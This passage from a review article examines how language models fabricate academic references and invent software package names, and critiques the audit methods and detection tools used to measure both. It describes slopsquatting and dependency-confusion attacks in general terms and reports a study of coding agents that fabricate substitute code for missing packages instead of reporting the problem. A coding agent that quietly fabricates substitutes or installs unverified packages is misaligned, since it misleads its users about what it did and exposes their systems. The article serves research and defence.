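One mistake was trusting damaged identifiers. The paper classed 154 references as phantoms because their DOIs returned a 404, and cited them as confirmation that models attach invented identifiers to real titles. But 29 of those DOIs stopped at "10.48550/ar", which is how the DOI of every arXiv preprint begins, and four more broke off at a similar point. The program had cut them short while reading the PDF, and a truncated DOI returns a 404 even when the paper is real.

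Damaged text did far more harm. İlter attributed 737 of the phantoms, which had title scores between 25 and 50, to real papers whose text had been garbled in extraction, but still included them in the headline rate, which would have been 3.7% without them. The paper also doesn't mention separating the title from the rest of the reference. If the program compared whole references with titles, even perfect matches would have scored badly. For example, an 80-character title inside a 200-character reference can score at most 40. The 737 phantoms had an average score of 36.8.

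The detector also treated references as nonexistent if it could not find them in Crossref or Semantic Scholar. Another 48 references scored below 25, and İlter called these probable pure hallucinations. Surveys of AI research often cite software, blog posts and technical reports, which both indexes cover poorly. İlter acknowledged this gap when discussing the references the program had left undecided, but not when discussing these 48.

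The fourth error concerned the undecided references, which made up 32.3% of the total. İlter assumed, without giving evidence, that 30% of them did not exist. He therefore raised the estimate from 17% to 26.7% and concluded that 17% was probably a lower bound.

The phantom rate hardly changed between September 2024 and January 2026. İlter interpreted this as an "equilibrium" between fast AI-assisted writing and slow human checking, but a constant error in reading PDFs would also produce a flat rate. The flat rate is a warning sign because Zhao and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues both found steep growth in fabricated references over roughly the same period.

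Of the 9,012 references the re-audit could check, 13 were fabricated. That rate, 0.14%, is about 120 times lower than the first estimate. With so few cases, chance alone puts the 95% range at roughly 0.08% to 0.25%, and the range is wider if the fabrications cluster in a few papers. The first version had also calculated that half of all valid references would disappear within 3.7 generations if each generation of papers copied references from the last. At 0.14%, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

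Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric, and an automated comparison of authors caught only two. The original method would probably have missed several of them too, since it gave any reference with a working identifier a score of 100 without checking the title or the authors. It therefore had little chance of catching the kind of fabrication that was actually present, and it also flagged genuine references as fabricated.

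### How accurate other checkers are

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests several checkers on two sets of references. The first has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 made by altering real ones, for example by replacing a keyword in the title, adding an author or changing the DOI. The second has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones collected from real manuscripts and public archives. The team's own checker, also called CiteAudit, extracts a reference's fields, searches the web and then scholarly sources, and has a language model judge whether the evidence matches.

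| Checker | Genuine references flagged, generated set | Genuine references flagged, real set | Fakes caught, generated set | Fakes caught, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 3.8% | 5.2% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 75% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 99% | 75% |

General-purpose models were inconsistent in how often they flagged genuine references. GPT-5.2 flagged none in the first set and 1,379 of 2,889 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly all of them in the first set and about a quarter in the second. Shi and colleagues watched such models work through their web interfaces and found that the models did not reliably search even when told to. A model that does not search can only judge whether a reference looks plausible, and fabricated references do look plausible.

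Xu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to judge 100 references, half of them invalid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, identified every invalid reference but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Shi and colleagues argue that their generated set is realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison covers only recall. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the genuine references in the generated set but 47% in the other, so a test on generated references can badly underestimate a checker's false-alarm rate.

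CiteAudit had the most balanced results, with an overall accuracy of 96.6% on the generated set and 94.9% on the real one. (Rao and colleagues quoted 90% for real references, perhaps from an earlier version.) But faulty references made up 14% of the real set, far more than in ordinary papers. With the same error rates, the precision formula gives 16% if 1% of references are fabricated, and 2.6% at the 0.14% found in İlter's re-audit. These figures are a little harsh, because CiteAudit also flags ordinary mistakes such as a wrong venue, which are more common than fabrications. But if it were used to detect only fabrications, most of its flags would be wrong.

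Xu and colleagues' tests of CiteVerifier show how the base rate of fabricated references affects precision. They ran it with the same threshold on two collections. On references written by models, about half of which were fabricated, 98% of the sampled alarms were correct. On 2.2 million references in published papers, it raised 2,530 alarms after the team had removed obvious extraction errors. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and confirmed 739 as invalid, a precision of 29%. Another 1,301 cited real papers, and 490 cited websites or other non-academic sources. Precision was lower on the published papers even though the false-alarm rate there was only 0.08%, compared with roughly 2% on the model-written references.

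To estimate how many invalid references CiteVerifier had missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 of those it had passed and found none. But that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which in a collection of this size would mean about 16,500 missed references, 22 times the number they found.

In the computing-education study, 30 of the 464 candidates, or 6.5%, were confirmed fabrications. People had already removed most of the false alarms from the author comparison, so this figure overstates the precision of the automated part. The program originally flagged 1,517 references, 1,278 for their authors and 239 for titles that Semantic Scholar could not match, which puts its precision at 2.0%.

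Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single one, because random extraction errors seldom cluster in the same paper. Sakai and colleagues flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and confirmed a fabrication in 295 of them. They confirmed one in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, 14% with two, 41% with three and 61% with four, and in all ten papers with nine or more. But checking only papers with three or more flags would have missed about two thirds of the confirmed cases. Ansari likewise found that 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers contained only one or two fabricated references.

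A checker can also rank references by how suspicious they look before it looks any up. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a classifier only on the text of references. Given one fabricated and one verified reference at random, it rated the fabricated one as more suspicious 88% of the time, and 83% of the time in a harder test of generalisation. That is accurate enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to accuse anyone of fabrication.

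Wrongly accusing someone of fabricating a reference can get their paper rejected. The chairs of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, rejected at least 647 submissions without review for fabricated references. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) used references from those submissions to build a benchmark that labels each field of a reference separately and allows three verdicts instead of two. They point out that a wrong title and a wrong DOI need different corrections, and a single verdict of "fake" doesn't show which is needed.

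### How common fabricated references are in published papers

The main studies each count something slightly different.

| Study | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Work does not exist, or its author list is substantially wrong | Usually under 1% of references; in 2025, about 1 in 20 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two |
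| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four archives | Titles with no match, beyond the rate before ChatGPT | 0.21–1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers, 2020–2025 | Untraceable work, or badly wrong details, confirmed by hand | 1.07% of papers; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 language-technology papers, 2024–2025 | No such work, or at least two main details wrong, confirmed by hand | 0.28% of papers in 2024; 2.59% in 2025 |
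| GPTZero | 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Unverifiable reference, confirmed by hand | 1.1% of papers |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 computing-education papers since 2021 | Provably false details and no matching publication | 30 references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026 |

A rate per paper is higher than a rate per reference because a paper has dozens of references. The 739 invalid references that Xu and colleagues confirmed affected 1.07% of papers but made up 0.03% of references. Some of these errors did not come from language models. Sixteen papers contained the same faulty reference to a 2020 machine-learning paper, AugMix, and many of the papers in the study appeared before ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers already had an invalid reference.

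Two teams checked NeurIPS 2025 papers for fabricated references, and their results show how much the choice of method matters. GPTZero reported at least one fabricated reference in 1.1% of the papers it scanned, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in about 5%. Russinovich and colleagues count a real title with a substantially wrong author list as a failure, and they report references that RefChecker flagged as likely fabrications, whereas GPTZero staff confirmed each case. GPTZero's tool also missed 28% of the fakes in tests by Shi and colleagues. The true share could therefore lie between the two figures, but nobody has published a reference-by-reference comparison.

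The gap is even wider in biomedicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit by Zhao and colleagues with one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. Both audits cover papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Topaz and colleagues, as quoted by Tay, reported 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 4 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in the archive were hallucinated by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues reported.

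The methods explain at least the direction of this gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million, and then filtered out false positives. A wholly invented article has no identifier unless the model also invents or borrows one, so the audit probably skipped many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues attribute any rise in unmatched titles since 2022 to hallucination. A delay in indexing new articles, for instance, would affect references from 2025 more than those from 2021, though their final search of Google Scholar should remove much of that effect. But they match only titles, so they miss chimeric references with real titles. They consider this a minor omission, which is hard to reconcile with the 17 in 30 that Denny and colleagues found.

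Zhao and colleagues audited four archives. bioRxiv (biology) had the lowest rate of hallucinated references, SSRN (working papers in social science and law) had the highest, and arXiv was in between at 0.39%. The widely quoted total of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 was calculated by assuming that the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year.

A strict definition of fabrication can shrink a count considerably, even within one study. When Denny and colleagues sorted references with a scheme adapted from Li, Lin and Ma, 225 fell into the category for hallucinated author lists. One of these cited a real brain-imaging article but omitted two of its six authors, a mistake people made long before language models. When the team counted only references with provably fabricated details, at most 30 of the 225 remained. That total is a lower bound on fabricated references because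 the team checked few references to work outside ACM. Of 73,968 references with no match in ACM's records, they followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite computing-education venues.

Despite these differences, the studies that track fabrication over time and confirm cases by hand all show it rising. The computing-education study found the most cases at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, where fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Sakai and colleagues counted 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

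### What models write before anyone checks it

Rates in raw model output are far higher. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 331,809 of the results with CiteVerifier. The share of invalid references was 14% for DeepSeek V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. All 13 models date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

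The task was harder than most real requests because the models had to supply a fixed number of references, whether or not they could produce that many real ones. All of Grok 4's references on artificial intelligence were invalid, and most recombined pieces of the example papers in the prompt, so part of the failure was also specific to the test. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, perhaps because, as Shi and colleagues observed, the models often did not use it.

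References to recent work were the least reliable. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for works supposedly published in 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Famous papers came up repeatedly across runs and were genuine. This pattern fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models get right what their training text repeats and guess at the rest.

Invalid references are far rarer in published papers than in model output. In the same study, half of the references that models wrote were invalid, compared with 0.03% of those in published papers. Screening after submission explains little of this difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, and that 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version. Three-quarters of the reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed said that they do not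 check references thoroughly. Most of the difference must therefore arise before submission, either because authors take few references from models or because they remove the invented ones, and neither study can separate these two explanations.

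## How often models invent package names

Unlike an invented reference, an invented package name can go straight into a command that a computer runs. A package is reusable code published under a name. To get one, a programmer types an install command such as `pip install requests`. The package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript) looks up the name in a registry, downloads whatever the registry holds under it, and fetches any other packages that package needs. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails.

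### The name in the code and the name to install

The name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name the programmer used to install it. For example, `pip install opencv-python` installs the image-processing package OpenCV, but code loads it with `import cv2`. The word after `import` names a module, a unit of code inside a package, and two packages can contain modules with the same name. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), the first large study of invented package names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can reliably identify the required packages from code alone.

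In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from its name on PyPI. Searching PyPI for import names therefore counts a correct line such as `import cv2` as an invention, unless someone has registered a package called cv2. In JavaScript the two names usually match, so this mistake mainly inflates the figures for Python.

### How a study counts inventions

Spracklen and colleagues used three methods to collect package names from models' answers to programming questions, so that they could look the names up in a registry list. They extracted install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. Finally, they repeated the original question and asked which packages would help solve it.

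Asking the model to list packages avoids the confusion between modules and packages, but the model may list packages that its code never uses. In the paper's detailed results, install commands supplied only about 3% of the names counted, and about 13% of those were invented, compared with 19.7% overall. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects lists that models write on request.

Checking names against a registry can also give wrong results. Spracklen and colleagues used registry lists from 10 January 2024, so they would have counted an invented name as genuine if someone had registered it before that date. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by accepting only packages that existed before the model's training data ended. In the Go language, package names are web addresses, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counts a package as invented if its address can't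 be reached, so a server outage would make a real package look invented. Registry lists also omit the modules that come with a language, and some studies have counted these modules as inventions, according to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026).

### The first large measurement

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript, with 19,200 questions per language. Half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The resulting 576,000 code samples led to about 2.23 million package mentions, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The invented mentions included 205,474 distinct names. The headline of The Decoder's *Slopsquatting* gives the rate as one in five code snippets, but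 19.7% is a share of package mentions, and a snippet can have several mentions or none.

On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names and open models invented 21.7%. All three commercial models were from OpenAI. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.6% of its Python names and 4.0% of its JavaScript names, while CodeLlama 7B invented 26% and 36%.

When writing Python, every model invented package names more often on topics that had become popular in the previous year. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also increased the rate. At the highest temperature, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its package names, and the open models invented more names than they got right.

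### The 2026 retest

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Early versions of the paper reported that 4.62–6.10% of package mentions were invented and that all five models had invented the same 127 names. In November 2026 Churilov replaced these figures with 3.63–5.02% and 104 names after checking the live registries instead of lists from 2025.

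The new check queries each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counts a name as absent only if all four results agree. It also compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so a name that someone registered afterwards still counts as invented.

Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 broke the registries' naming rules. Across all five models, 2,282 of the 3,445 distinct names in the earlier count remained, so the earlier method, used as a tripwire, would have had a precision of about 66% on distinct names.

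Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the commercial models of 2024. Comparing the rates by language gives a less even picture:

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.4% | 2.0% |
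| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 6.0% | 2.7% |

In JavaScript, each of the five newer models invents package names less often than any of the three older ones, but in Python none of them does better than GPT-4. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the retest, does no worse than the commercial ones.

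The two studies collected names differently. Churilov read install commands and import lines, and found less than one package mention per answer. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked for lists, and got about four names per Python sample from GPT-4 Turbo.

Reading package names from import lines may explain why Python now looks worse than JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues found. Churilov rules this out because he removed the import names of real packages. But the conversion table he used covers only about 1,157 common modules, and he acknowledges that rarer ones still count as inventions. Krishna and colleagues, who also read import lines, found Python worse than JavaScript too. Churilov also keeps any name that appears at least once in an install command. If he then counts every mention of that name, one wrong install command could make many correct import lines count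 as inventions.

GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting, gave no usable code for 32% of the questions. Its rate therefore depends on whether package mentions or answers are counted. It has the highest share of mentions that are invented (5.0%) but the lowest share of answers with an invented name (2.2%).

### Two studies with much higher rates

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models on Python, JavaScript and Rust and report that the share of responses with at least one invented package ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. These rates are not comparable with the share of package mentions that are invented. Each model gave 455 responses per language (13 tasks, each asked in seven ways and repeated five times), so the lowest rate represents a single response.

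Some of the tasks tended to encourage invention. One of the seven wordings was a request for five libraries, whether or not five existed, and one task was to create a table in "StrombergDB", apparently a fictional product. Models invented packages nearly twice as often in response to leading requests like these, so the results are more useful for comparing models than as overall rates. Larger models generally had lower rates, as did models with better scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test.

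*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a rate of 22% for Rust, whose packages are called crates. The rate was 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27% for Claude 4 Opus, several times higher than any rate in Churilov's retest. A parsing error probably accounts for much of this. The study's program treated the first part of any expression like `tokio::spawn` as a crate, but Rust uses the same notation for modules and data types. For example, `thread::spawn` is correct once the code has imported `thread` from the standard library. The names `thread` and `duration` are the most common supposed inventions, with 1,086 and 828 occurrences.

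Zheng and colleagues attribute 45% of the invented names to models misusing real module names. They describe no step in the program that checks whether the code had already imported the name. They class most of the rest, such as `httpresponse` and `myenum`, as near-misspellings of real crates. Those two look like ordinary data types in lower case, and `MyEnum` is a typical name for a type that the example code itself defines.

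The rate also stayed at about 20% whether the Qwen model had 0.5 billion or 32 billion parameters, and raising the temperature from 0 to 5 barely changed it. As with İlter's phantom references, a rate this stable is more likely to come from the detector than from the models.

### Where the names come from

Spracklen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits separate each of 76,489 invented Python package names from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, the range of a typical misspelling. Another 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more.

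These edit distances are only a rough guide to how a name arose. Aikido, a security company, describes 38% of the names as "conflations" that join two real names, but that figure appears to be the share three to five edits away. Spracklen and colleagues did not count such blends. A short distance can also be a coincidence, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names shared by all five models were within two edits of a registered package.

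In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which exists, and `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not. Both names combine the word "exporter" with a type of data and a destination. The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts this kind of error.

Some invented package names are real names for something else, such as a module. The web framework Ember has a module called `@ember/service`, which programmers import but cannot install separately because it comes inside Ember's main package. Models try to install it anyway. Churilov suggests that tutorials cause similar errors when they call a package by a module name or an informal name, and that different companies' models learn the same wrong name because they train on much of the same public text.

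Other invented names come from a different programming language. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for only 0.8%. Some of the JavaScript matches may be coincidental, since npm, the JavaScript registry, is by far the largest. Packages deleted from PyPI accounted for only 0.17%.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

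An attacker who registers an invented package name gains only if a model writes that name again. Suppose one model invents a package in 20% of its answers but never repeats a name, while another invents one in 1% of its answers and uses the same name in half of those. Over a million answers, the first model invents 200,000 names, none of which an attacker could have predicted. The second invents a package in 10,000 answers, and registering the repeated name would match 5,000 of them.

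To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) points out that this repetition lets an attacker predict invented names by asking a model the same questions other users ask.

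The 43% may overstate what ordinary users would see. In the main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. The researchers do not give separate settings for the repetition test. If they kept the low temperature, it could also explain the split between "always" and "never", since a model would repeat names when asked for packages directly from the original question but vary them when working from newly written code.

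Churilov ran the models mostly at their defaults, so his evidence of repetition doesn't depend on this setting. The 104 names that all five models invented make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). They occurred 26 times each on average, compared with 1.7 for the others. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Both results fit a pattern in which most inventions are rare but a small group of names comes up repeatedly.

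Not all of the shared names are available to attackers. The earlier count of 53 open names included 41 that PyPI's security team had left open and 12 npm names that the security company Socket considered registrable. That count applied to the old list of 127 names, and Churilov has not updated the count.

### Whether models can recognise or avoid their own inventions

Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether names were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek identified their own inventions with over 75% accuracy, but CodeLlama called most names valid. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 89% precision and recall on names it had generated itself.

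Precision and recall of 89% would not make it a good tripwire. If the test used equal numbers of real and invented names, those scores imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of real names. When only 3.6% of names are invented, as in GPT-4 Turbo's Python output, about 23% of the names it flags would be invented.

The researchers then tried three ways of reducing invented package names in two open models. In the first, retrieval, they searched a database built from 20,000 popular packages and added the five most relevant entries to the prompt. In the second, they asked the model to check its own names and try again, up to five times. In the third, they trained the model further on answers without invented names.

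| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training had by far the largest effect, but it made the models worse at writing code. DeepSeek's success rate on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, as expected, since it classifies most names as valid.

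Retrieval has had mixed results since then. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models in four languages and found that retrieval reduced inventions in only 18 of the 32 combinations. They also scored how useful the recommendations were, because a model can lower its rate of invention by naming fewer packages. Always choosing the most probable next word gave the best compromise between usefulness and a low rate of invention. When prompts already contained a fabricated package name, the rate of invention rose by up to 45 percentage points.

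### Coding agents that can query a registry

All these rates come from models that answered without tools. A coding agent can run the install command, see it fail and correct the name. *YUL* (2026) examines two current combinations, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For Python and JavaScript, both usually add packages with commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which look up the latest release in the registry. The study counts outdated versions, not invented names, so it gives no rate to compare with Churilov's. It does suggest that many invented names would now cause an install error before they reached the finished code.

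An agent can also respond to a missing package by writing a substitute. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tests this with software projects that need a package the agent cannot obtain. The agent can either report the problem or invent the missing part. A registry check would not detect the substitute, because the agent does not have to install anything under the missing name.

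## Attacks that register the invented names

An invented package name does little harm while nobody has registered it, because the install command fails. In slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models invent and publishes a package under it. The same command then installs that person's code.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, described the attack in 2023, but the name "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, and Andrew Nesbitt, a developer of open-source tools, were discussing how a registry's logs of failed requests show which missing packages people try to install. When Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested this one, based on "slop", slang for careless AI output. Nesbitt then posted it on Mastodon.

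### From an invented name to an infected computer

The attack requires three events in order. First, a model gives more than one person the same name for a package that doesn't exist, as models do with some names in the repetition tests described earlier. Then an attacker registers that name. Finally, a developer or a coding agent installs the package because the model recommended it.

The number of infections is roughly the number of relevant requests, times the share of answers that contain the name, times the share of those answers that lead to an install. If 100,000 people ask a question, 1% of the answers contain the name, and half of those lead to an install, the attacker reaches 500 computers.

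A malicious package can do damage during installation, because package managers such as npm can run the package's own script with the permissions of whoever started the install. According to Durnas's article for the security company Aikido, *What is Slopsquatting?*, the script usually collects the access keys stored on the computer and sends them to the attacker.

A coding agent that installs packages without review makes these attacks more likely to succeed. A developer who types the install command, or whom the agent asks for permission, may notice an unfamiliar name. If the developer has turned off those permission requests, nearly every answer that contains the invented name leads to an install. The agent also gets no error to correct, because the attacker has registered the name and the install succeeds.

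Two older attacks also rely on registering a name that someone will install by mistake.

| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker registers |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person mistypes a package name | A misspelling of a popular package |
| Dependency confusion | A package manager takes a package from the public registry instead of a company's private one | The name of the private package |
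| Slopsquatting | A model writes a name that does not exist | A name that models invent repeatedly |

A well-known typosquat from 2017 was `crossenv`, which imitated the npm package `cross-env`. npm now blocks new names that are too close to existing ones. This rule may also block some invented names, since most of the names that all five models in Churilov's retest invented were close to a registered one. Durnas argues that the rule does not help against slopsquatting, because invented names resemble nothing in particular, but this evidence suggests that claim is too strong.

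Dependency confusion became widely known in February 2021, when the researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used it to run code inside more than 35 large companies. If a company keeps a private package called `payroll-tools` at version 2.1, an attacker can publish a public package with the same name and number it 99.0. Some package managers with access to both will install the one with the higher version number. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* describes a recent case in which many of the packages were numbered 99.99.99. Such high numbers can help distinguish dependency confusion from slopsquatting, which doesn't involve a private package with the same name.

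The two attacks could also overlap, although this is speculation so far. If a model has learned a company's private package name from leaked code, it may suggest that name to the company's own developers, and an attacker could then use a single public registration for both attacks.

### Harmless demonstrations

To show that someone has fallen victim to slopsquatting, an investigator would need evidence that a model suggested the package name and that the person installed the package for that reason. Download counts are weak evidence of the second point because they include downloads by mirrors, which copy every package, and by scanners, which inspect new ones for malware.

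In early 2024 Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool, which connects to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, installs under the name `huggingface_hub[cli]`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and people or programs downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had put the wrong install command in the instructions for one of its public projects.

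This case settles the first point, because Lanyado saw models suggest the name before he registered it, but it leaves the second uncertain. Durnas calls the downloads authentic but does not explain how anyone separated them from automated ones. Some may have come from people who copied the command out of Alibaba's instructions and never asked a model. The real tool's command was also called `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. Lanyado did show that a stranger could register a name models recommended and collect thousands of downloads.

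Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the npm name `react-codeshift` in January 2026. The name appears to combine those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in a set of 47 instruction files for coding agents, which a language model had written and someone had published all at once. Other users copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By the time Eriksen found the name, it was in 237 repositories, the online folders where developers keep a project's code.

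After the registration, `react-codeshift` received a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the copied instructions. That is plausible, because the instructions told agents to run the package, but mirrors and scanners could easily produce that many downloads too, so the reason for the downloads is less well supported than the origin of the name.

The case also shows that an invented name can spread even if a model invents it only once. Here a model probably wrote the name once, and people spread it by copying the files. An agent that later uses the name from such a file is following written instructions rather than inventing a name, so measurements of how often models invent names do not cover it.

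### Malicious packages with suspicious names

`unused-imports` was a malicious npm package whose name looks like a shortened form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real tool that finds code a program no longer needs. In early February 2026 it still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that developers may have been following a model's advice or an outdated web page, or that their projects may already have listed the package and kept reinstalling it. npm has since put the name under a security hold. Durnas says Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended. A person who half-remembers the real name could also drop the prefix, and the article's example of a model making this mistake is an imagined exchange.

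The PhantomRaven campaign was much larger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* (2025), it comprised 126 npm packages with a total of 86,434 downloads and had been running since August 2025. The malware stole access keys for npm, for the code-hosting site GitHub and for the systems that companies use to build software. At least 80 of the packages were still available when Koi Security, the company that discovered the campaign, published its findings on 29 October.

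The registry copies of PhantomRaven's packages contained almost nothing. In one example, the only code printed "Hello, world!". The packages fetched the malicious part during installation, using an npm feature that lets a package require another one from any web address, not just from the registry. A scanner that read only the registry copies would have found nothing wrong. Koi Security traced the accounts to one person, who had opened them with numbered email addresses.

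The Hacker News (2025) reported that, according to Koi, the attacker chose the names by slopsquatting rather than at random. The names may well look like a model's inventions, but resemblance alone does not show that a model ever wrote them, and it is even weaker evidence of why anyone installed the packages. The packages averaged 686 downloads each over about three months, and many of those downloads could have been automated.

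At least one detail points to dependency confusion instead. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* examined the package `petstore-integration-test`, whose versions ran from 1.0.0 to 1.0.3 and then jumped to 99.0.0. Such a jump is typical of that attack and would not help a slopsquatter. The attacker may have combined several ways of choosing names, or copied the numbering from other campaigns.

The attacks continued after Koi's report. Endor Labs (2026) found 88 more packages, published in three waves between November 2025 and February 2026, and 81 of them were still on npm at the time of writing. The theft in PhantomRaven was real, but it is much less certain that models led people to the packages. In 2026, months after Koi's report, Durnas still answered the question of whether slopsquatting was happening with "We think so."

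### The npm flood of August 2026

In August 2026 an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting in its headline, but in the text reports only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting" names. Only the first of these explanations involves a language model's mistakes.

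Other companies soon counted more packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 packages in 865 published files, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 components. Both call the campaign Flooding Dropper, and The Hacker News (2026) calls the malicious downloader WEL1DROPPER. When a developer's program loaded one of the packages, the downloader fetched more malware suited to Windows, macOS or Linux.

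Sonatype found that the attacker seemed to be generating accounts and packages automatically. Many package names combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later") with other words, as in `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`. Sonatype does not call this slopsquatting in its report. For slopsquatting to work here, a model would have to write that exact six-word name, and nothing suggests that any model does. The attacker seems more likely to have registered a large number of generated names in the hope that some would get installed.

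Dependency confusion is a better candidate than slopsquatting. According to The Hacker News, the flood may have grown out of Moika, a dependency-confusion campaign from April 2026 with more than 250 packages. The macOS malware contained the web domains of Russian financial companies, which suggests that the attacker was targeting payment firms. The package names, which are full of payment terms, could be guesses at the names of those firms' private packages. This explanation is also unproven, but it accounts for the names, while the slopsquatting label is based only on how they look.

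### Wrong addresses for real projects

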